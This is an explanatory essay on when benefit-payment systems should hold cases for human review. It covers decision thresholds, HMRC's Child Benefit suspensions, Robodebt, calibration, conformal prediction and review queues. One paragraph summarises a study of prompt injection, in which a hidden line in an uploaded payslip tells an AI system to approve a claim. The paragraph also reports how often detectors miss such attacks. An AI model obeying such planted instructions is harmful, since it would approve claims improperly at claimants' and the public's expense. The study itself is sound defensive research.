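Engineers building pattern-recognition machines faced a simpler version of this problem. When a machine cannot classify a case reliably, it can either guess or leave the case to someone else. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the second option to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for leaving cases undecided and how the error rate falls as the machine leaves more of them undecided. In this literature, "rejecting" a case means leaving it undecided, so a rejected benefit claim would be one that went to a caseworker.

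Chow's rule sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and a fixed value between 0 and 1 for declining to answer. The machine should decline when the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a penalty of 0.2 for declining. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. If delay does no harm, the payment rule reduces to Chow's rule. The system holds when p exceeds c ÷ (L·(1 − r)), which is the cost of a review divided by the loss it could prevent.

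A benefit agency should be careful about copying all of Chow's rule. The rule lets a machine refuse a claim without human review when it rates a refusal as nearly certain to be correct, which Scotland's benefits system deliberately prohibits. The basic version also assigns the same penalty to every held case, although a delay harms the tenant more than a solvent company. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which the penalty varies from case to case, so D could differ for each household.

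All these rules need an accurate estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If the software puts the chance of a mistake at 60% when it is really 30%, the agency will hold payments it should have made, even if it has priced the delay carefully.

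### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers let some wrong payments through and refuse some right ones. Let *a* be the share of cases the reviewer decides correctly, and *W* the harm of refusing someone who is entitled to the money. A hold now stops only a fraction *a* of the wrong payments, and it exposes every rightful recipient to a small risk of refusal as well as a delay. The rule becomes

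a·p·L·(1 − r) > c + (1 − p)·(D + (1 − a)·W)

The table applies both versions to the £400 payment. The imperfect reviewer is right 90% of the time, and a wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm.

| Harm from the delay | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a 90% accurate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% |
| £50 | 20% | 40% |
| £500 | 65% | 71% |

Reviewer error makes the biggest difference where the delay is harmless. An agency can't freely hold payments even to people who can wait, because it will wrongly refuse a tenth of the rightful recipients whose payments it holds.

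Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a rule that accounts for reviewer error but not delay. Their software predicted whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm migrating salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the system should send a prediction of safe water for review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of warm water when that chance exceeds 33%. The two predictions therefore need different thresholds, as do a benefit system's checks on payments and on suspensions.

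Yu and colleagues also proved that sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those same cases. Their software was right on about 93% of the days it would have sent to a reviewer. In their simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A reviewer who is right less often than the software can still be worth paying if she catches the most expensive errors, but an agency has to measure her accuracy to know whether she is.

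Chow's rule, which uses only the software's confidence, was the simplest method and did best on this river. It cost 0.416 a day, against 0.567 for a more elaborate model that was slightly better at ranking which predictions were likely to be wrong. The costs were illustrative, and the reviewers were simulated, with errors that fell at random. Real caseworkers probably make more mistakes on the doubtful cases, which are the ones a system sends them.

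### What the delay costs a household

D grows with the length of the hold, often in jumps, such as when the tenant's rent falls due. The threshold therefore rises as a hold gets older, even if nobody learns anything new about the case. A 40% chance of error justifies a hold that does £50 of harm but not one that does £500. A long review queue increases the harm done by every hold in it.

A system can repeat its comparison of a wrong hold and a wrong approval while the hold is running. Releasing the payment will not undo the harm the hold has already done, so the hold's side of the comparison should include only the further harm that the person waiting for the money will suffer before a reviewer reaches her case.

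The same missing sum also does more harm to a poorer household. A family with £2,000 in savings can cover the gap until the money arrives, but a family with no savings has to borrow, leave a bill unpaid or buy less food. An agency that uses one average figure for D will hold too many payments to poor families and too few to comfortable ones.

Agencies have some reason to hesitate before varying D by household. They often don't know what people have saved, and if claimants learn that the rules are more lenient for poor households, dishonest ones will try to look poor. An agency can reduce the problem by relying on facts that are hard to fake, such as earnings reported by employers, or by shortening the maximum hold for low-income families instead of raising their threshold.

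Any threshold implies a price for the harm done by delay, even for a child's missed meals, which some people will say nobody can price. A designer can calculate that price by solving the formula for D: D = (p·L·(1 − r) − c) ÷ (1 − p). If the agency holds the tenant's £400 whenever the chance of error reaches 10%, it is acting as though the delay did her no more than £11 of harm. Officials who would be embarrassed to defend that figure should change the threshold.

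### Child Benefit and the flight records

HMRC had to make this trade-off when it looked for families who had moved abroad and were still collecting Child Benefit. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how the exercise went wrong.

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC may collect the money for years. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office checked these against airline records to find people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

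Before contacting anyone, experienced HMRC staff looked up each match in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax. Someone with a current British wage had probably not emigrated, so staff dropped the case and the payments continued. This check removed 527 people. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible.

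The pilot shows how much good evidence can change p. The 2,245 people found ineligible were about 1% of the random sample, 54% of the matches that staff investigated, and 61% of those left after the PAYE check. HMRC took the 61% figure as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately, but that reasoning relied on p and barely addressed D. Officials expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden", although they would also be without the money.

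HMRC then expanded the exercise using temporary workers, because the experienced staff it had planned to bring in from tax credits, an older benefit, were not available in time. Reading PAYE records, its best check, takes judgement, and at a workshop in May 2025 operational staff decided to leave it until the end of each enquiry. Nobody formally assessed how this would affect eligible families. The Home Office's search also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

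By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* cites an internal document, obtained by an investigative news site, that gave the expected share of ineligible claimants as 64%. By April 2026 HMRC had found 9,010 people (38%) ineligible and cleared 14,156 (59%). The other 3% were still under review.

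The flight records had known weaknesses. They included people who booked a flight but didn't travel, and they missed the returns of people who flew out and came home by ferry or train. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, so no airline records their return to the UK. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC had sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and cleared 744 of them. For that group p was about 10%, so the national average was badly wrong for them.

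Some of these errors affected people who were already in trouble. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes one woman who did not board her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Using cancelled plans as evidence generally carries this risk. People cancel trips because of illness and other emergencies, so the families wrongly flagged may be less able than average to cope with a suspension.

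HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims, and that its staff made each suspension by hand. The case is still relevant to automated systems because staff were working through a list produced by data matching, suspending payments first and asking questions afterwards. People who follow a procedure like that for thousands of cases do little to correct a badly chosen default.

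After calls from claimants rose sharply in October, HMRC stopped opening enquiries and trained the new staff to do a simpler PAYE check. By mid-November it had automatically restored payments to 5,327 people, more than a fifth of everyone it had suspended, using records it already held when it suspended them. At the end of December, at least two months after the suspensions, HMRC had still not cleared about 1,600 of the 14,400 families it eventually found eligible, according to Marks's monthly figures. HMRC could not give auditors an average time for restoring payments, so it does not know how large D was.

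Compensation doesn't measure the harm either. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 claimants, or about 23 pence for each of the 14,156 families it cleared. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be paid. People who have just answered 73 questions about their lives may not want to contact HMRC again to complain, so the small number of complaints, which HMRC cited as a good sign, may understate the harm.

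### The price of a month's notice

In March 2026 HMRC began a second rollout with a different default. It now checks PAYE records first, then writes to the claimant and keeps paying. If she does not reply within a month, it suspends the payments and gives her another month before deciding whether to end them. It also uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

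The change separates the decision to review a case from the decision to hold the money. HMRC had a strong case for making the enquiries. It estimated the first rollout's gross savings at £60 million from about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. Under its original plan, an enquiry would cost about £230, so it would pay for itself even with only a 4% chance of finding an ineligible claimant. Suspending payments during the enquiry needs its own justification, and the review cost, c, drops out of that comparison because it is the same whether or not payments continue.

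Neither HMRC nor the National Audit Office has published an estimate of what a month's notice would have cost in the first rollout. A rough estimate can use the 2026–27 Child Benefit rate for a first child, which is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month.

| | Suspend at once | Give a month's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 9,010 ineligible claimants | HMRC pays nothing more | HMRC pays about £1.06 million more, and may recover some of it |
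| 14,156 cleared claimants | Families wait a month for about £1.66 million | Families get their money on time |

A month's notice would have cost HMRC £1.06 million in extra payments, less than 2% of the £60 million it says it saved, so notice would not have endangered the exercise. The £1.06 million is harder to compare with the £1.66 million withheld from eligible families, because they eventually got that money back and their loss is the harm of going without it. Divided among the 14,156 cleared claimants, the £1.06 million comes to about £75 each, so notice is the better default if a month without £117 does the average eligible family more than £75 of harm. If HMRC could recover half of the extra payments, that threshold falls to about £37.

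A month's delay would cause a comfortable family less than £75 of harm, but a family that goes overdrawn, or a mother in hospital who learns that HMRC suspects her of fraud, could suffer far more. Nobody has measured the average harm, so we can't conclude from this calculation that HMRC chose wrongly, but the break-even figures show how much the dropped check mattered. With the pilot's mix of cases, the break-even harm was nearly £190 a family, which made immediate suspension easier to defend. In Northern Ireland it was about £13, and a letter demanding medical records and bank statements could do that much harm by itself.

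These figures are approximate for several reasons:

- They assume one child per claim. The average is about 1.7, which would raise both totals by nearly half but leave the ratio between them much the same.
- They use a rate slightly higher than the one in force in 2025.
- They treat every hold as lasting a month, when some families waited days and others waited until the new year.
- HMRC may have miscounted both groups. It let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved abroad. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

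According to The Detail, claimants overturned around 14% of HMRC's findings of ineligibility in the pilot on appeal. New evidence may explain some of these reversals, but a review can end in a wrong refusal, and only people who appeal get one corrected. Marks's later count for the first rollout, from July 2026, was about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible, which raises both totals in the table by around £30,000.

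Suspending payments first does have advantages that the sum leaves out. It gives claimants a strong reason to answer quickly, and it denies dishonest ones a month's notice in which to prepare false papers. Early results from the second rollout don't suggest that giving notice has caused a serious problem. Of about 650 cases closed by late July 2026, HMRC had found almost half ineligible. That share may well rise, because HMRC tends to clear eligible people first. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases it had closed by the end of December were ineligible, and by July the share was 39%. But the restored PAYE check also removes eligible people before the enquiry starts, so the second rollout's higher rate is not evidence that notice itself works better.

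Marks expects total savings to be less than the £350 million originally forecast. He did not say how much of the shortfall was due to giving notice and how much to opening fewer enquiries.

### Holding everyone to find two frauds

More than a third of the families HMRC suspended were ineligible, but the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, tried a hold on a group in which hardly anyone was committing fraud. From 14 April to 17 May 2025, the agency waited three days before it began processing telephone claims so that it could run new fraud checks, according to *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans.

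Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* cites an internal agency document showing that checks for phone fraud flagged fewer than 1% of more than 110,000 claims. Only two claims had a high probability of fraud, and neither was confirmed. The document also reported a 25% slowdown in processing retirement claims and a "degradation of public service".

Holding 110,000 claims for three days each added 330,000 claim-days of delay, or 165,000 for each probable fraud. About one claim in 55,000 was probably fraudulent. Even if the checks cost nothing and each delay did only one dollar of harm, the hold would have been worthwhile only if it had prevented at least $55,000 in unrecoverable losses per fraud. At five dollars of harm per delay, it would have had to prevent at least $275,000 per fraud.

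The true delay may have been larger or smaller. Staff narrowed the checks to certain types of claim after objections inside the agency, so the hold may not have covered all 110,000. Someone who applied months before retiring might have lost nothing by waiting three days. But if the holds slowed the office, they also delayed claims that nobody was holding. AARP quotes a union official who called the holds a factor in the growing backlog but blamed staff shortages more, and the agency cited a surge of people reaching 65.

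Officials introduced the hold amid confusion about base rates. An engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40% of calls to change the bank account for a benefit came from fraudsters, but the agency's figure was that 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved a phone call. Suppose people make 40,000 honest changes by phone and criminals attempt 100 frauds, 40 of them by phone. Phone calls then account for 40% of the fraud, but only about one call in a thousand is fraudulent. A designer who mistook the first figure for the second would here set p hundreds of times too high.

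When fraud is rare, even a good detector can also flag mostly honest claims. Suppose 10 of 110,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest claims. It will flag about 1,100 honest claims along with the nine fraudulent ones, so a flagged claim has less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. Holding only the flagged claims would still be far better than holding all of them. The SSA moved in that direction when it dropped the three-day hold but continued to screen every phone claim, so the screening evidently did not require everyone to wait.

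The best argument for the hold is that criminals may have stopped making false phone claims because they knew every claim would be delayed and checked. A count of detected frauds would miss that benefit. The agency made a similar argument for its checks on changes to bank details. In Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, a spokesperson said that up to 72% of people whose requests were flagged did not try again, and estimated that those tools saved $19.9 million. The article points out that some of these people may have been real beneficiaries who gave up. Employees also regard changes to bank details as a separate problem from false claims, so the figures provide little evidence about the three-day hold.

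Deterrence could still have justified the hold. If each fraud would have permanently cost the agency $10,000 and each delay did $5 of harm, the hold needed to catch or prevent about 55 frauds to break even, which can't be ruled out from the counts. To measure deterrence, the agency would have to announce the hold in some regions and not in others, then compare how many false claims people attempted in each. Delaying a random sample of claims would not work, because criminals would not know which claims were in the sample and would respond to the policy as a whole.

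## Detecting the uncertainty that should trigger a hold

The threshold formula requires a reliable estimate of p, the probability that an action is wrong, so the system has to detect uncertain cases. Some warning signs are visible in the records before any model runs, such as a blank field, an old address or conflicting entries in two databases. Others come from the model, such as a low confidence score or a different answer when the same case is run again.

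### Missing, stale and conflicting records

A blank field is easy to detect, but programmers often hide it by filling in a standard value so that the next calculation can run. If the software turns the tenant's blank income field into zero, every later step uses that zero, which looks like a real income. The software should instead store "unknown" as a separate value and stop any rule that needs the field.

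An out-of-date field is harder to catch because it looks complete. The software can catch it only if each field has a record of when somebody last confirmed it and a maximum age suited to that type of information. An address might stay valid for a year, and earnings from casual work for a fortnight. The date of the last database update is a poor substitute, since last night's copy may contain an address that nobody has checked since 2019.

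A conflict between two records is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, even if one is more official. Both may be right, as when a tax office holds a worker's earnings for the year and a benefit agency holds her earnings for each fortnight. Agreement between records can also mislead if one database copied the figure from the other.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used conflicts of this kind to claim debts from people who had received benefits. Its scheme, later known as Robodebt, relied on the annual earnings that employers had reported to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided each person's annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what they had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was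 higher, the system invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, the agency demanded repayment.

Comparing the two sets of records was not new. The Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains that officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if doubt remained, required the employer to supply exact figures. Robodebt dropped most of that work and planned reviews of 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. When the benefits agency did not know what someone had earned, it used averaging, which assumes steady earnings. Its staff guidance, Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, acknowledges using averaging where there were "unexplained differences"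 between the two figures.

An invented example shows how that assumption creates a debt. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then leaves her job to study. From January to June she earns nothing, correctly declares nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the Australian tax year, which starts in July, and the system spreads it over 26 fortnights.

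| January to June | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10% penalty the scheme could add. If her employer had reported her exact dates of work, the system would have assigned all her earnings to the months before she claimed and found no debt. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had similarly worked full-time for half a year and then studied.

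Few recipients had the steady earnings that averaging required. An analysis of government data for the Royal Commission, which its author summarised for Austaxpolicy, found that at most about 10% of people who had earnings while on benefits had stable incomes over a financial year. Among those on youth payments, it was under 3%. More than 90% of those with variable incomes had periods when their earnings differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight.

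The government argued that people could correct the figures and that it used averages only if they did not. That might be reasonable if letters reliably reached people who could answer them, but the agency wrote to addresses that could be years old and left out the responsible team's telephone number to push people online. It asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had said to keep payslips for six months. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan describes people clicking "Next" at the end of a long web page without noticing that this meant accepting the debt.

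In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the agency, so it could have expected most cases to end in averaging. By late January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. People's failure to respond was a second sign of uncertainty, but the agency treated it as confirmation.

Government lawyers also warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not fit legislation that based benefits on actual fortnightly income, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one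 official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

*Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports that a federal judge put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against roughly 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that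 the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The first payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and those that need individual assessment will start in mid-2028.

Some recipients had been overpaid, and it was sensible to look for them among the mismatches. Nobody knows how many of the debts would have been worth collecting once payslips arrived. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government provide a clear route to review wherever it automates decisions, publish business rules so that experts can examine them, and not recover disputed debts unless the law expressly allows it. These measures help people who already face a debt. To prevent false debts, the software also needs an outcome called "earnings unknown", which holds the debt until somebody obtains the fortnightly figures. In the example above, an employer's report covering 26 fortnights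 and a benefit claim covering 13 would have triggered it.

### Calibration

Where a model estimates p, its estimates should match what happens. A model is calibrated if, among all the payments to which it gives a 20% chance of being wrong, about 20% are wrong. An agency can test this by checking a random sample of payments thoroughly and grouping them by the model's estimate. Suppose it checks 1,000:

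| Model's estimate | Payments | Found to be wrong | Actual share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Only the first two groups are calibrated. With a threshold of 40%, the agency would hold the 50 payments in the third group, although their true risk of 30% is too low to justify it.

Engineers often summarise calibration as the average gap between estimate and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here the gap is 30 percentage points for 5% of the payments and zero for the rest, so the average is only 1.5 points. That looks excellent, even though the model is miscalibrated for all the payments the agency would hold. A designer should check calibration separately for cases near and above the threshold and for different groups of people, since incomplete data can make a score reliable nationally but wrong in one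 region, as happened with HMRC's travel records.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In this sample, 85 of the 1,000 payments were wrong, so a model that gave every payment an 8.5% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the agency no way to choose which payments to hold.

In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) tested whether a model could learn to abstain instead of relying only on a threshold. The model read a passage and a statement and answered yes if the passage supported the statement, no if it contradicted it, and "TBD" if it did neither. It was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test pairs, and its average calibration gap on a separate set was 3.4 points.

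But of the 14,064 pairs that called for TBD, the model answered yes or no to 2,872, or 20%. Its average confidence was 74% in the mistaken yeses and 67% in the mistaken nos. For instance, given a passage containing "clever man, Bauerstein", it rejected with 71.5% confidence the statement that Bauerstein was an old man, though nothing in the passage indicated his age. A system that accepted any answer with confidence above 70% would have acted on that one.

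A confidence threshold still helped: when Chandrasekaran withheld the tenth of cases where the model was least confident, its average score across the three answers rose from 0.825 to 0.863 on the rest. The two methods can therefore be combined, but the threshold needs testing on files that experienced staff agree nobody could decide as they stand. The figures may not apply to benefit files, because the training data came mostly from public collections of sentence pairs.

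### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it can assign a very high probability to one of them even when a case is unlike any in its training data. Out-of-distribution checks look for such cases separately. The simplest checks flag values that never appeared in training, such as a new type of work permit. Others measure how far a case is from its nearest training examples and hold it if the distance is too great.

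These checks also flag harmless novelty, such as a redesigned form, and they miss changes in what the same data means for a decision. If a legislature lowers the earnings limit, a file that was eligible last month may now be ineligible without looking unusual. Staff who know that a rule is about to change should retest the model before the change takes effect, because measures of distance won't detect it.

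*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable confidence scores are on unfamiliar inputs. It studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in ordinary text, such as a line in an uploaded payslip telling the system to approve the claim. Three detectors scored 47,611 inputs, including disguised attacks and harmless text that resembled attacks, and passed uncertain cases to a larger language model for a final decision.

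One detector, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, missed 93% of the attacks at a cut-off of 50%. The average probability it gave that a missed attack was an attack was about 1%. Lan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on separate data, to make its probabilities more realistic. The average rose to 29%, still below the cut-off. The scaling didn't change the order of the cases, so the same ones would go to the reviewer first.

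The detectors had to send 91.9% to 92.6% of all inputs to the reviewing model to cut missed attacks to 1%. The system still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs, because Lan and colleagues had set the reviewer to block almost anything doubtful. The escalation rate would be different in a live service, since 88% of the test inputs were attacks. An operator would also find it harder to locate the point at which the system misses only 1% of attacks, because the researchers used the correct answers to find it.

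Thresholds based on a model's uncertainty can miss its confident errors. Systems usually hold cases that score in the middle of the scale, where the model is unsure, so they let through a wrong approval that the model scored at 1% risk. Widening the band enough to catch such cases means reviewing nearly everything. Checking a random sample of confident approvals takes less work and can show whether these errors occur.

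### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction converts a model's scores into a short list of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take past cases with known answers that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A larger result means a worse miss.
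3. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With n cases and a permitted error rate of α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.3 to make the list. If the model gives "eligible" 85% and "ineligible" 15%, only "eligible" makes the list and the payment can proceed. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both make the list and the system defers the case.

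The right answer will be on the list at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor model produces more lists with both answers on them. The guarantee requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A change in the law or a new kind of fraud breaks that assumption. So does the common shortcut of using only investigated claims as the past cases. Agencies mostly know the right answer for those claims, but they investigated them because they looked suspicious.

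The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases, so accuracy can be lower among the cases the system decides alone. If half the lists contain both answers, those lists cannot be wrong, so every error falls in the other half. The system could then be wrong in 20% of its automatic decisions and still meet the guarantee. A designer who wants to limit wrong approvals has to measure their rate among the payments that go ahead.

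### Telling a model when to defer

A designer can offer the model a "defer" option and describe when to choose it, instead of setting a threshold on a score. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with typed decision models, which pick from a fixed list of options rather than writing free text. For each question or customer request, four fairly small models chose from fifteen named categories and a fallback called "Other".

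Each request had four versions. Its correct category was either one of the fifteen categories or part of the fallback, and the instructions described the fallback either by listing the categories it covered or, equivalently, by excluding the ones named elsewhere. The models got all four versions right for 18% to 81% of requests, depending on the model and the dataset.

In a separate test, the model Intern correctly identified the category of 329 questions. With the exclusion wording, it chose correctly on 98% of these questions when their category was on the list, but on only 23% when the correct choice was "Other". On one dataset, another model, JevK5, used the fallback correctly at similar rates under the two wordings (57% and 59%), but its choice changed between wordings on a third of the requests, which comparing only the averages would not reveal.

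Xie and colleagues also gave the models a rule much like the pricing formula. They supplied the estimated quality of a fast answer and a slow one, along with the extra cost of the slow one, and told the models to defer if the gain in quality exceeded the weighted cost. They paired each case with one in which a different weight reversed the right choice. None of the four models got both cases right in any pair, and two never deferred. When the researchers did the arithmetic for them, two models got every pair right, but a third still failed on more than half.

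It is safer to have the model estimate p and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold. The estimate can still be wrong, but the hold rule no longer changes with its wording. Xie and colleagues found a similar benefit when Intern only named the category and code chose the option. On one dataset, Intern then handled 66% of questions correctly whether or not their category was listed, up from 21% with the exclusion wording.

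They also set a threshold using conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits the average rate of a chosen error. They aimed to keep unnecessary use of the fallback to 5%, and the threshold achieved this under both wordings in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. But in the worst case, a model handled only 3.6% of requests correctly in all four versions. Similarly, an agency can meet a strict target for wrong holds and still let through payments it should have stopped.

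### Thin evidence and changing answers

A model may be confident because it read the file correctly or because it filled a gap with a guess. One remedy is to require it to cite evidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tried this on automated job interviews, where an incomplete answer doesn't show that a candidate lacks a skill. The system advanced a candidate only if it found positive evidence on all three criteria for a skill, and rejected one only if it found evidence of poor practice. Otherwise it deferred. Code checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the answer.

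The final version added a stability check. Each invented interview answer had three wordings. When an AI-assisted check judged that they meant the same thing, the system kept its recommendations only if all three led to the same firm decision. Alsayed compared the methods on 216 test answers, using reference judgments mostly prepared with AI.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
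|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 154 | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 200 | 9 (4.5%) |
| Evidence labels, quotation check and stability check | 184 | 7 (3.8%) |

Seven of the nine disagreements under the evidence labels came from answers deliberately written with too little information. The plain scores had the lowest disagreement rate, partly because they left many more answers undecided. A threshold may look accurate largely because it passes many cases to someone else, so an agency comparing thresholds needs to see the number of deferrals beside each error rate.

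The stability check withheld 11 more decisions in the test, ten of which agreed with the reference. About 4% of decisions disagreed before the check, so finding one disagreement among 11 was little better than picking decisions at random. The check did better in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld disagreed, compared with 14% of all decisions before the check. All ten unnecessary deferrals in the test occurred because two wordings led to "advance" and the third to "defer", and the rule required all three to agree. Requiring only two of the three to agree would have allowed those ten decisions to proceed, but might also have let through some errors that the stricter rule would block.

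The percentages don't measure hiring mistakes, because the answers were synthetic and the same family of models wrote most of the reference judgments. A repeat test gives reason for doubt when the answer changes, but it can't detect a mistake the system makes on every run. Robodebt and the Wells Fargo software, for example, would have repeated their mistakes each time.

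## Matching holds to reviewers' capacity

Detecting a doubtful case helps only if someone has time to review it. Every hold adds a case to the review queue, and a hold that should last a day can last months if reviewers fall behind. As reviewers get busier, waiting times grow much faster than the workload.

The arrival rate is the number of cases that join the queue each day. The service rate is the number a reviewer can decide in a day if she always has one waiting. Dividing the arrival rate by the service rate gives her utilisation, the share of the day she spends on cases.

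Suppose the tenant's agency has one reviewer, who takes 24 minutes over an average case and can decide 20 in an eight-hour day. If 16 cases arrive each day, she is busy 80% of the time. Some cases still have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. Six may come in one hour and none in the next, and she can't use a quiet period to decide cases that haven't arrived yet. As her utilisation rises, she has less idle time to catch up, so one busy morning can delay cases for days.

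The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times vary at random around their average, and that one reviewer does all the work. The average time from hold to decision is then

1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

| Utilisation | Cases arriving per day | Average time from hold to decision | Average number of cases on hold |
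|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 2 working hours | 4 |
| 95% | 19 | 1 working day | 19 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 5 working days | 99 |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 99% lets the agency decide fewer than four extra cases a day, but each case takes 20 times as long from arrival to decision. A month-long pilot will make the staffing look better than it is, because at 99% a queue that starts empty takes years to build up to its average of 99 cases.

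Cases are finished much sooner when reviewers share a queue than when each has a separate list. If ten such reviewers share a queue and are 95% busy, the average case takes about an hour instead of a day, because a case waits only while all ten are occupied.

The last column of the table follows from Little's law, which holds for almost any stable queue, however irregular the arrivals:

average number of cases on hold = arrival rate × average time on hold

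An auditor can check an agency's figures by multiplying the number of cases it holds each day by the average hold time in days, which should roughly equal the number of open cases. If the agency holds 19 cases a day and reports an average hold of one day, it should have about 19 cases open. If it has 190, either the reported time is wrong or the queue is growing.

The law also gives a quick estimate of waiting time. In November 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had about 90,000 unprocessed claims for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, and was processing about 9,000 a week, according to The Canary, which cited BBC Verify. That implies an average wait of about ten weeks. The queue was still 91,000 in late December, when Toth and Maddox (2024) reported in *Revealed* that some pensioners had waited more than 100 days for the winter fuel payments that now depended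 on those claims.

### When cases arrive faster than staff can decide them

The M/M/1 formula works only while the service rate is higher than the arrival rate. If 22 cases a day reach a reviewer who can decide 20, the queue grows by two a day. After a working year of 250 days, she has 500 cases waiting, or 25 days' work, and the wait keeps growing instead of settling at a stable average.

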